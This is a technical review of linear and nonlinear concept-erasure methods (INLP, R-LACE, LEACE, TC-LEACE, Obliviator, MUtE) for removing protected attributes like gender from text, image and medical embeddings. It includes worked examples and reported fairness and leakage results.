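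INLP also did better than hard debiasing on some of Gonen and Goldberg's other tests. Male and female names no longer had significantly different associations with careers, mathematics or science. But the correlation between a profession's original gender bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time.

### A game between eraser and classifier

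Ravfogel and colleagues concluded in 2020 that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Two papers from 2022 showed that removing one can be enough. One of them, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only the direction between the two groups' mean embeddings. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP gave better WEAT scores, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could already no longer find gender. The extra rounds are therefore unlikely to have been removing subtler traces of it.

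Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treated erasure as a game. An eraser chooses a projection P that removes k directions, and a classifier chooses weights θ to predict the attribute from what is left:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\;\sum_{n}\ell\left(y_n,\;\theta^\top P x_n\right)$$

Here xₙ is the embedding of example n, yₙ is its attribute, and the loss ℓ measures the classifier's error. The classifier minimizes the total loss, and the eraser maximizes it. INLP, by contrast, removes only the directions that the latest classifier used.

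Searching over projections is difficult because a projection either removes a direction completely or leaves it alone. The R-LACE method therefore allows partial removal during the search, and alternates between small improvements to the classifier and to the eraser. On GloVe vectors, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50% by removing a single direction, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20.

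If the classifier uses least-squares regression, the game has an exact solution: removing the direction in which the embeddings covary with the attribute. With two groups, this is the direction between their means. In the four-point example, the means are (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), so the direction is (3, 1) instead of INLP's (1, 1). Removing it takes one step and leaves one dimension intact. Both groups then consist of the same two points, (−0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, −0.6), so the group can no longer be identified.

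### Why equal means are enough

*LEACE* (2023) proved more generally that embeddings are linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean embedding. Equivalently, every coordinate of the embedding must have zero covariance with the attribute labels.

A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's mean embedding, so if the means are equal, the average output is the same for every group. The usual training losses, such as squared error, are convex, so the average loss over a group's outputs is at least the loss at their average. Replacing the predictor with a constant equal to that average therefore never increases the loss, which is why equal means are sufficient.

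Equal means are also necessary. If the means differ, a linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess. Adding a small linear term along the difference between the means raises the output for one group relative to the other, which reduces the loss. Two groups have only one difference between their means, so removing one direction is enough. With k groups, at most k − 1 directions need to be removed.

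"No linear classifier can find it" slightly overstates the guarantee, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. Suppose an embedding is a single number, with the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 in group 1 and −1, −1, −1 and 3 in group 0. Both means are zero, so a linear predictor trained with squared error outputs a constant. Yet the rule "positive means group 1" is right for six of the eight examples. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can also still rank one group above another after the means are made equal.

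### The smallest edit that works

Setting every embedding to zero would also make the means equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) instead finds the edit that achieves linear guardedness while moving the embeddings by the smallest mean squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

The symbols mean the following:

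- x is the original embedding, r(x) is the edited one, and 𝔼[X] is the mean of all embeddings.
- Σ_XZ contains the covariance of each coordinate of the embedding with each attribute label.
- W is the whitening matrix, which Ono and colleagues also used to correct WEAT. It is the (pseudo)inverse of the square root of the embeddings' covariance matrix, Σ_XX.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.
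- P, with the subscript WΣ_XZ, is the perpendicular projection onto the directions that covary with the attribute after whitening.

LEACE thus centres and whitens the embedding, picks out the part that covaries with the attribute, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For two groups, and a covariance matrix that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to:

$$r(x)=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{\delta^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta}$$

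Here δ is the difference between the group means, and its length makes no difference. In the four-point example, the overall mean is zero and δ can be written as (3, 1). The covariance matrix and its product with δ are:

$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top of the fraction is then x₁ + x₂ and the bottom is 3 + 1 = 4, so LEACE subtracts (3, 1) times (x₁ + x₂)/4.

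| Group | Original point | After plain projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.6) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0.2, −0.6) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 0 | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −0.6) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 0 | (−2, 0) | (−0.2, 0.6) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

LEACE moves every point by 1.5 in one coordinate and 0.5 in the other, a squared distance of 2.5. Plain projection along the difference in means moves two points by a squared distance of 1.6 and two by 3.6, for an average of 2.6.

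Both methods slide the points parallel to (3, 1) until they land on a line. Plain projection uses the line perpendicular to (3, 1) and moves each point to the nearest place on it. But guardedness doesn't require that line, and LEACE uses the one that minimizes the mean squared distance the points move. The reduction is small here, but in another four-point example, from *LEACE*, the mean squared distance falls from 2 to 1.

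The two groups in the table end up identical, so no classifier of any kind could tell them apart. Usually only the groups' means match, so nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the attribute. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) showed in *MidSteer* that a common way of steering language models away from a concept is a special case of LEACE.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

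The developers of all three methods tested them by predicting occupations from biographies, as Prost and colleagues did, but with BERT embeddings. The table shows the classifier's accuracy and its gap in true-positive rate between men and women, before and after erasure.

| Method and study | Directions removed | Occupation accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (2020) | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
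| INLP (2022) | 100 | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| R-LACE (2022) | 1 | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| LEACE (2023) | 1 | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 1 | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

The starting gaps differ between studies, so the methods are best compared within the same study. In the 2022 study, INLP and R-LACE both reduced a linear probe's accuracy on gender from 99.3% to about 53%, no better than guessing. INLP also lowered accuracy on occupation by seven points, while R-LACE lowered it by almost nothing.

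LEACE's main result, a gap of 0.084, seems to come from a classifier trained on the original embeddings. Refitting the classifier on the edited embeddings raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining reduction of about 20% is close to the 25% that R-LACE achieved with a classifier retrained after the edit. A developer who erases gender by removing one direction and then trains a new classifier can therefore expect a modest benefit.

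The benefit was smaller still for a BERT model fine-tuned to predict occupations. R-LACE reduced its gap from 0.123 to 0.117, and INLP with 100 directions reduced it to 0.113. Both reductions are about the size of the variation between training runs. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the connection between how well gender can be predicted and the true-positive-rate gap is "not clear cut". One reason is that these methods can equalise the means of men and women overall without equalising them within an occupation such as nursing. INLP's developers tried to address this in 2020 by training each classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, which may help explain why the gap they measured fell by almost half.

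### Erasing grammar from language models

The LEACE paper also uses erasure to study how much language models rely on grammar, by removing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In BERT, the part of speech was still partly predictable after 20 rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE erased it by removing 17.

LEACE removes so little that the researchers could apply it to every layer of larger models, a procedure they called concept scrubbing. They fitted an eraser to the first layer, passed the edited embeddings to the next layer, fitted another eraser there, and so on. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model would not work reliably, because each edit changes what later layers receive.

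The table shows how many bits the models needed per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier erasure method that ignores correlations between coordinates.

| | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Prediction from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost no harm, so the models evidently depended on the part-of-speech information. LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models tested, but it still left Pythia 12B worse than a method that uses only the frequency of words and word fragments. An edit that changes embeddings as little as possible can therefore still have a large effect on a model's output. *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts than part of speech, and it does not test gender erasure in these larger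 models.

### Preserving what the task needs

Erasing an attribute reduces accuracy most when the attribute and the task are correlated. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on a classifier trained to distinguish happy from sad tweets in African American English and Standard American English. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets, erasing dialect reduced accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English, erasing dialect narrowed the gap in true-positive rate between the dialects from 0.45 to 0.15 but reduced accuracy from 84% to 67%.

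Some of that loss is unavoidable if the classifier had been using dialect as a shortcut. But erasure can also weaken useful information that happens to lie in a similar direction. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, addressed this with a method called SPLINCE. It looks for a projection P that meets two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0,\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}$$

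The projection must make the embeddings linearly guarded, as in LEACE, so that no linear classifier can find the attribute. It must also preserve the embeddings' covariance with the task label Y exactly. No projection can do both if the attribute and the task covary with the embedding along the same direction.

Suppose the four points in the example are job applicants, all qualified except the one at (−2, 0). The covariance between the embeddings and being qualified is (0.5, 0), and LEACE reduces it to (0.125, −0.125). SPLINCE keeps it at (0.5, 0) by sliding the points along (3, 1) to the horizontal axis, so that each group has one point at (−2, 0) and one at (2, 0). This moves the points by a mean squared distance of 5, compared with 2.5 for LEACE.

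Both edits merge the same pairs of applicants into single points, so SPLINCE preserves no distinction that LEACE loses. A new linear classifier trained without a penalty on large weights would make the same predictions from either version. This holds in general because the two methods remove the same directions and differ only in where they place the points.

SPLINCE can help when a developer keeps the old classifier, which relies on the task signal having its original strength. It can also help when training penalises large weights, since a classifier needs larger weights to use a weaker signal. However, He et al. proved that when a two-valued attribute and task are correlated, an eraser that hides the attribute overall and keeps a linear task signal must leak some information about the attribute among people with the same task label.

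In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) trained a transformation of the embeddings to reduce the overlap between the attribute and the task, then applied existing erasure methods. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose by an average of 21.89 points, while leakage stayed about the same. This suggests that much of the damage from erasure comes from overlap that developers can reduce.

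### What the guarantee assumes

LEACE equalises the group means in the sample used to fit it, but the means of new data may still differ, as He and colleagues point out. Suppose the true means in the four-point example were (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The eraser fitted to the original points would move these means to (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and a linear classifier could use the difference to predict the group.

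This error can be large when embeddings are long and the sample is small. If embeddings have d numbers and the sample has n examples, split equally between two groups that started far apart, the groups' true means remain roughly √(4d/n) standard deviations apart after erasure. For embeddings of 768 numbers, as in the standard version of BERT, 1,000 examples leave a distance of about 1.75. If the groups have bell-shaped distributions, an ideal linear classifier would then be right about 81% of the time. With 100,000 examples, it would be right about 53% of the time. A real attacker would do somewhat worse because it must estimate the difference from data.

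*A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) found such leakage in image embeddings. A linear attacker scored between 0.585 and 0.598 on data not used to fit LEACE. LEACE guarantees that a linear probe will fail on the fitting sample, so that failure is no evidence of protection. Developers therefore need to test an eraser on separate data.

LEACE can also remove the wrong direction if the labels contain systematic errors. Random errors matter less, because they shrink the measured difference between two groups but keep its direction on average, so LEACE still removes the right one. Systematic errors change the direction. For example, if annotators put the point (2, 0) in group 0, LEACE would remove the direction (1, 1) instead of (3, 1). The true groups would then have means of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a linear classifier could get three of the four points right. Annotators who judge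 gender by hair length could cause this kind of error, because their mistakes would depend on something the embedding records.

Finally, an eraser works only for the encoder whose embeddings it was fitted on. If the encoder continues to train, it can move information about the attribute into directions that the eraser does not remove. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) addressed this by refitting LEACE every five passes through the training data.

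## What can still be recovered after linear erasure?

A nonlinear classifier can still recover the protected attribute from a linearly guarded embedding. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with the values −1 and 1 in group A and −3 and 3 in group B. Both groups have a mean of zero, so LEACE would leave the numbers unchanged. But the absolute value is always 1 in group A and 3 in group B, which is enough to tell the groups apart. A neural network needs only two hidden units to compute it, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

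Real embeddings can leak in the same way. For example, He and colleagues applied LEACE to four image encoders' embeddings of CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing lipstick. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random person who has the attribute higher than a random person who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. On photographs of new people, linear classifiers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

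### Training an encoder to defeat a classifier

Adversarial training is an older way to hide an attribute from nonlinear classifiers. A network called the adversary learns to predict the attribute from the embedding, while the encoder learns to serve the task and make the adversary fail:

$$\min_{\text{encoder, task classifier}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\left(L_{\text{task}}-\lambda L_{\text{adversary}}\right)$$

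Each L is a classifier's error, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the attribute. R-LACE is based on a similar game, but its eraser must be a projection and its classifier must be linear.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg found that even when the encoder defeated its adversary, a new classifier trained on the finished embeddings could still recover the attribute. This can happen because the encoder is trained only against that one adversary. For example, if the adversary is linear, the encoder can place one group at −1 and 1 and the other at −3 and 3. A linear adversary can't separate these groups, but a later nonlinear classifier can by using absolute value.

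A failed probe can mislead researchers in the same way. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained a network to hide an attribute in embeddings. Neural-network probes then did no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, was right about 80% of the time on the same embeddings. The neural networks did about as well once the researchers had compressed the embeddings into fewer dimensions. The original embeddings still contained the information, but in a form that made the first probes hard to train.

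### Matching whole distributions

To prevent every possible classifier from recovering the attribute, an eraser must make the embedding statistically independent of it. This means that the whole distribution of embeddings, not only the mean, must be the same in every group.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH)$$

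K contains the similarity of every pair of embeddings, L contains the similarity of every pair of attribute labels, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is high when examples with similar embeddings tend to belong to the same group. For the four numbers above, L is 1 for a pair from the same group and 0 otherwise. If the similarity of two embeddings is their product, HSIC is zero even though the groups differ. If similarity instead falls with distance, as in exp(−(x − x′)²/8), HSIC is 0.07, and it would be zero if both groups had the values −1 and 1.

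With X as the original embedding, R as the edited one, Z as the attribute and Y as the task label, Obliviator trains a small network to minimise approximately:

$$\text{HSIC}(R,Z)-\tau_y\,\text{HSIC}(R,Y)-\tau_x\,\text{HSIC}(R,X)$$

The last two terms preserve useful information, and a developer without task labels can drop the term containing Y. The full objective also has a term that preserves information from the previous round. After each round of training, a separate step selects features of R that are strongly related to what the developer wants to keep and have no covariance with the attribute. The process then repeats.

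With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent. But training is not guaranteed to bring it to zero, and Akbari and colleagues say that guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure is an open problem.

Obliviator was tested on BERT embeddings of the occupation biographies and of two sets of tweets, in which dialect stands in for race. Each result is the accuracy of the best of ten nonlinear probes. Obliviator brought this accuracy close to the rate achieved by always guessing the larger group. The best of the earlier methods tested, which included INLP and an adversarial method, left it 8 to 14 percentage points above that rate. The last traces took the longest to remove. In one run on the biographies, reducing gender accuracy from 60% to the guessing rate took about two-thirds of the eight minutes.

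*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses a more direct method, mapping every group to the same bell-shaped distribution. It rotates all the embeddings in the same way. Then, separately for each group, it replaces every coordinate with the value at the same percentile of a standard bell curve. It repeats these two steps 70 times for the biographies and 150 times for tweets. In the four-number example, −1 and −3 are each the lower value in their group, so both become −0.67, while 1 and 3 both become 0.67. The groups now match, and low values can still be distinguished from high ones.

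MUtE chooses a mapping based on an example's group, which it predicts with a classifier. Its guarantee holds only if that classifier is always right. If it misclassified the 3 as a member of group A, MUtE would place the 3 far above A's other values, where it would stand out.

The third method is a conditional encoder-decoder from October 2026. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce the edited embedding r and a decoder to rebuild the original from r and the attribute z. They minimise:

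$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left\|x_i-\text{decoder}(r_i,z_i)\right\|^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(R,Z)$$

Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, r doesn't need to contain it. In the four-number example, r could be just the sign, −1 or 1. The decoder would multiply it by 1 for group A and by 3 for group B, which restores every number exactly.

Simai and colleagues proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and R is independent of Z, no other deterministic edit that hides the attribute can retain more information about X. The proof starts from an identity that holds whenever R is computed from X and is independent of Z:

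$$I(X;R)=H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid R,Z)$$

The left side is the information that R retains about X, and H measures uncertainty. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. Uncertainty can't be negative, so no other edit can retain more information about X. If all four numbers are equally likely, X contains two bits of information. The sign retains one bit, and the group accounts for the other.

Training may also fall short of this guarantee. The theory assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the attribute, which is not true of biographies, where occupation and gender are correlated. In Simai and colleagues' simulations, stronger correlation did not increase leakage, but the method lost more of the information tied to the attribute.

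### What nonlinear erasure costs

The table compares results on BERT embeddings of the biographies. Guessing gives the correct gender about 54% of the time, and occupation accuracy was about 80% before erasure.

| Method | Gender accuracy after erasure | Occupation accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| MUtE | 53% | 70% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | 56% | 61% |
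| Conditional encoder-decoder | 56% | 74% |

The last three rows come from Simai and colleagues, whose method used no occupation labels. It beat the better version of Obliviator by about 5 to 7 points on embeddings from GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA models, although gender could still be predicted from the LLaMA embeddings with 63% accuracy.

MUtE's leakage figure is less certain than the others. Saillenfest used only one kind of probe, a standard neural network trained for at most 20 passes through the data, and Akbari and colleagues found that such a probe can miss a lot of leakage. MUtE's utility depends on the dataset. On the biographies, its occupation accuracy was 15 to 19 points higher than that of two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM. On tweets, its sentiment accuracy was slightly lower than theirs, at 71.0% compared with 73.3% and 73.1%.

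Nonlinear erasure narrowed the gap in true-positive rate between men and women more than linear erasure did. Obliviator reduced the gap from 0.157 to 0.046 and MUtE from 0.164 to 0.091, while LEACE with a refitted classifier reduced it by about 20%. Some of this improvement may come from lost accuracy, because lower true-positive rates for both genders limit how large the gap can be.

Saillenfest also used MUtE without erasing anything. Its mappings are reversible, so it can turn the embedding of a man's biography into an estimate of what the embedding would be for a woman. Training on 50,000 real embeddings and 50,000 of these estimates reduced the gap from 0.171 to 0.105, while occupation accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. A developer who wants smaller disparities but doesn't need to hide gender might prefer this to erasure.

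### When erasure must destroy other information

The four numbers are an unusually easy case because each group has two equally likely values that an eraser can pair up. According to Saillenfest, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) achieves the best possible balance of privacy and utility under similar conditions. These conditions require every group to have the same number of distinct embeddings, with matching probabilities, and no embedding to occur in more than one group.

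Suppose group B instead had three equally likely values, −3, 0 and 3. A deterministic eraser could then make the groups match only by giving every example the same value, because probabilities of one third can't add up to one half. That would destroy all the information in the values. An eraser could keep some of it by adding randomness or allowing a little leakage.

Correlation between the task and the attribute also limits accuracy. Suppose 70 of 100 people in group A have an illness, and 30 of 100 in group B. A diagnosis that is independent of group must give both groups the same share of positive results, say 50%. Even at its most accurate, it would miss 20 ill people in group A and wrongly diagnose 20 healthy people in group B. Its accuracy could therefore be at most 80%, however good the embeddings were.

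Akbari and colleagues used the tweet experiment from the INLP study to measure how much erasing dialect lowers sentiment accuracy. With the balanced sample, reducing a probe's accuracy on dialect to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. With the 80% split, in which most happy tweets were in one dialect and most sad ones in the other, the same level of erasure lowered it from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of dependence. In such a sample, sentiment predicts dialect, so an eraser that removes everything related to dialect must also remove some information about sentiment.

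### Leakage among people with the same label

Correlation also makes it impossible to hide an attribute completely. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B are ill, anyone who knows a person's diagnosis can make an informed guess about their group without seeing an embedding. Conditional leakage is the additional information about group that the embedding reveals among people with the same diagnosis.

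When the rates differ, any eraser that hides the attribute overall and keeps a linear task signal, including SPLINCE, must leave some conditional leakage. To prove this, He and colleagues considered a linear score that reveals nothing on average about group within a label. Such a score has one average for ill people, g₁, and one for healthy people, g₀, whatever their group. If π is the share of a group that is ill, the group's average score is g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀). The difference between the groups is:

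$$(\pi_A-\pi_B)(g_1-g_0)$$

Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since π_A and π_B differ, g₁ must equal g₀, so ill and healthy people have the same average score.

Linear erasure can create conditional leakage that wasn't there before. For example, suppose a score is 1 for ill people and 0 for healthy people, and that 70% of group A and 30% of group B are ill. People with the same diagnosis all have the same score, so you can't use it to tell which group they belong to. Subtracting each group's average score makes both averages zero, but ill people now score 0.3 in group A and 0.7 in group B, so you can tell every ill person's group from their score.

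The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasers. If the rates differ, a score that carries information about the task can't be independent of the attribute both overall and within each label. Equal rates remove this conflict, but the embedding can still leak the attribute when the task label is known. Suppose two fair coins determine the task label and the attribute, and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone gives no information about the attribute, but combined with the task label it determines the attribute exactly.

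To separate conditional leakage from guessing by label, He and colleagues calculate the highest AUROC that the label alone allows:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{label}}=\frac12+\frac{|\pi_A-\pi_B|}{2}$$

With rates of 70% and 30%, this ceiling is 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.70. We can check this by drawing one person from each group and guessing that the ill one belongs to group A. The guess is right if only the person from A is ill, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The two have the same diagnosis with probability 0.42, and these ties count half, adding 0.21 for a total of 0.70. An attack score above this ceiling proves conditional leakage, but a score below it does not rule leakage out.

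### Changing the target of erasure

He and colleagues' alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), uses the same formula as LEACE but removes only the directions that covary with the attribute within each task label. There are at most two such directions when the task and attribute each have two values. The embedding keeps the difference between groups that comes from their different rates of the task label. Fitting TC-LEACE requires task and attribute labels for every example, but the fitted edit works on new embeddings without labels.

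TC-LEACE's target is the linear counterpart of requiring equal error rates across groups, while LEACE's corresponds to demographic parity. TC-LEACE therefore makes sense only if the task label is trustworthy. If past managers rejected qualified women, a label that records whom they hired contains that discrimination, and TC-LEACE would preserve the label's association with gender.

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. This attribute is medical rather than social, but its strong correlation with the diagnosis makes the test demanding. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Guessing whether a tube was present from the diagnosis alone could achieve an AUROC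 of at most 0.886. The table gives AUROC for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting the tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
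| Detecting the tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, an attacker still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. Two common checks would not have revealed this leakage. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and the attack on all patients scored below the ceiling. TC-LEACE left the leakage within diagnoses about the same but reduced the linear classifier's accuracy loss by 76%, from 0.176 to 0.042.

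LEACE also created a disparity between treated and untreated pneumothoraces. Before erasure, the linear classifier was slightly better at distinguishing treated cases from images with neither condition (0.949, compared with 0.886 for untreated cases). After LEACE, it was much worse on treated cases (0.614, compared with 0.808). This follows from the proof, because LEACE has to lower the scores of patients with tubes to give both groups the same average. With TC-LEACE, the figures were 0.887 for treated cases and 0.854 for untreated ones.

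By this measure, a published method for protecting medical embeddings did worse than no protection. The method subtracts the average difference between groups, much as in the illness-score example. It raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within a diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944, and the AUROC also rose with the two other encoders tested.

A linear attacker still scored 0.624 after TC-LEACE because the method's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. Few patients had a tube without a pneumothorax, so TC-LEACE estimated one of its directions from about 100 positive examples with 768 numbers each. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they released, a linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but only 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. A neural network still reached 0.655, so hospitals would need other protection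 against nonlinear attacks, such as restricted access.

The CelebA test covered 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other to be hidden. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label could still predict the hidden attribute among images with the same label, with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900 depending on the encoder. They kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over guessing. TC-LEACE lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01.

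How much TC-LEACE helped the task depended on the strength of the correlation. In the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, it removed about two-thirds of the linear classifier's loss in comparisons between people from different groups. In the weakest third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Developers can check beforehand whether TC-LEACE is worth using, because He and colleagues' formula predicted this part of LEACE's loss from the original embeddings with an average error of about 0.003.

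## How are image encoders and image-text models debiased?

Developers can apply LEACE or Obliviator to image embeddings as easily as to word embeddings if they have a label for every person, but they often don't. Most methods designed for image-text models such as CLIP instead try to balance the people who appear in search results or generated pictures. At least two of these methods do this, yet a probe can still predict gender from the resulting embeddings with about 95% accuracy.

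### Why pictures are harder than words

Hard debiasing computes a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he". Photographs offer no such matched pairs, and averaging over many pictures of women and men doesn't help if the two sets of pictures also differ systematically in other ways. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of smiles, which appear more often on female-looking faces in web pictures. A gender direction computed from such pictures would partly measure smiling.

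Labels for gender and race are scarce, and retraining is rarely possible. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, and outsiders don't have that data and usually lack the computing power to repeat the training.

Image-text models are harder to debias because both encoders are biased. CLIP ranks photographs by the cosine between the query's embedding and each photograph's. Suppose "doctor" has a component of 0.1 in the male direction, while photographs of men have 0.3 and photographs of women −0.3. Gender then adds 0.03 to each man's score and subtracts 0.03 from each woman's. Setting the query's component to zero removes this effect. But "doctor" may also lie close to suits and grey hair, which are more common in the photographs of men, so men would still tend to score higher.

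Gender is also relevant to some queries. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) accept that a search for "19th century dockworker" should return mostly men, and that someone who asks for "a male doctor" wants a man. They therefore aim for balance only on queries they consider neutral, such as "a good person".

### Corrections learned by training

Berg and colleagues left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained two extra vectors that go in front of every text query, like two invented words. For training they used FairFace, a collection of about 108,500 face images with labels for gender, race and age, and ten queries of the form "a photo of a smart person". Each training step works as follows:

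1. CLIP computes the similarity between a face and each of the ten queries.
2. An adversary, a small neural network, predicts the person's gender from those ten scores.
3. The adversary changes to reduce its error, and the two vectors change to increase it.

If men and women receive the same scores for "smart", "criminal" and the other adjectives, the adversary cannot predict gender from the scores better than chance. Vectors that made every query meaningless would have the same effect, and the vectors did make retrieval less accurate. On the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the highest gender skew in the top 1,000 results fell from 0.233 to 0.073, but the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right picture in its top five also fell, from 85.9% to 64.2%.

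Berg and colleagues therefore added a second training goal, matching ordinary captions to their pictures. Skew then fell by 52%, to 0.113, and caption retrieval rose to 88.5%. Retrieval rose partly because the training and test captions came from the same collection, Flickr30K. Training on those captions without debiasing raised it to 90.6%. Accuracy on ImageNet, which is a better check, fell by about 1%.

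When trained on FairFace without the second goal, the learned vectors reduced skew by 69% on FairFace and by 37% on UTKFace, another collection of faces. When trained on UTKFace, which is about a quarter of the size, they reduced skew on FairFace by only 8%. Training against gender bias also lowered racial skew by 40%, which Berg and colleagues found encouraging. However, those vectors had reduced CLIP's caption retrieval performance by a quarter, so racial skew could have fallen partly because the queries had lost their meaning.

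DeAR (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023) corrects the image embeddings. A network computes a residual r(x) for each image embedding x, and x + r(x) replaces x. The network learns residuals that make a classifier fail to predict protected attributes, while a reconstruction penalty preserves the original content. Unlike a projection, the correction can take a different form for each image.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested DeAR on several tasks in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*. In image search with CLIP's ViT-B/32 version, it lowered gender skew from 0.172 to 0.139 without making retrieval worse. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, however, DeAR raised the share of pictures showing the wrong gender from 2% to 45% when the prompt specified a man or a woman. Nearly all of these errors were in the same direction, and prompts that left gender open produced the same gender in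 99.9% of pictures. The test was harsh because Seth and colleagues designed DeAR for image embeddings, while this kind of generator relies on text embeddings. Still, a developer who reuses a learned correction for a new task needs to test it again.

### Directions taken from prompts

Text can supply the matched pairs that photographs lack. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) embeds prompts that name a group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and uses them to find the directions to project out of the text embeddings. The method needs no training or labelled photographs and does not change the image embeddings.

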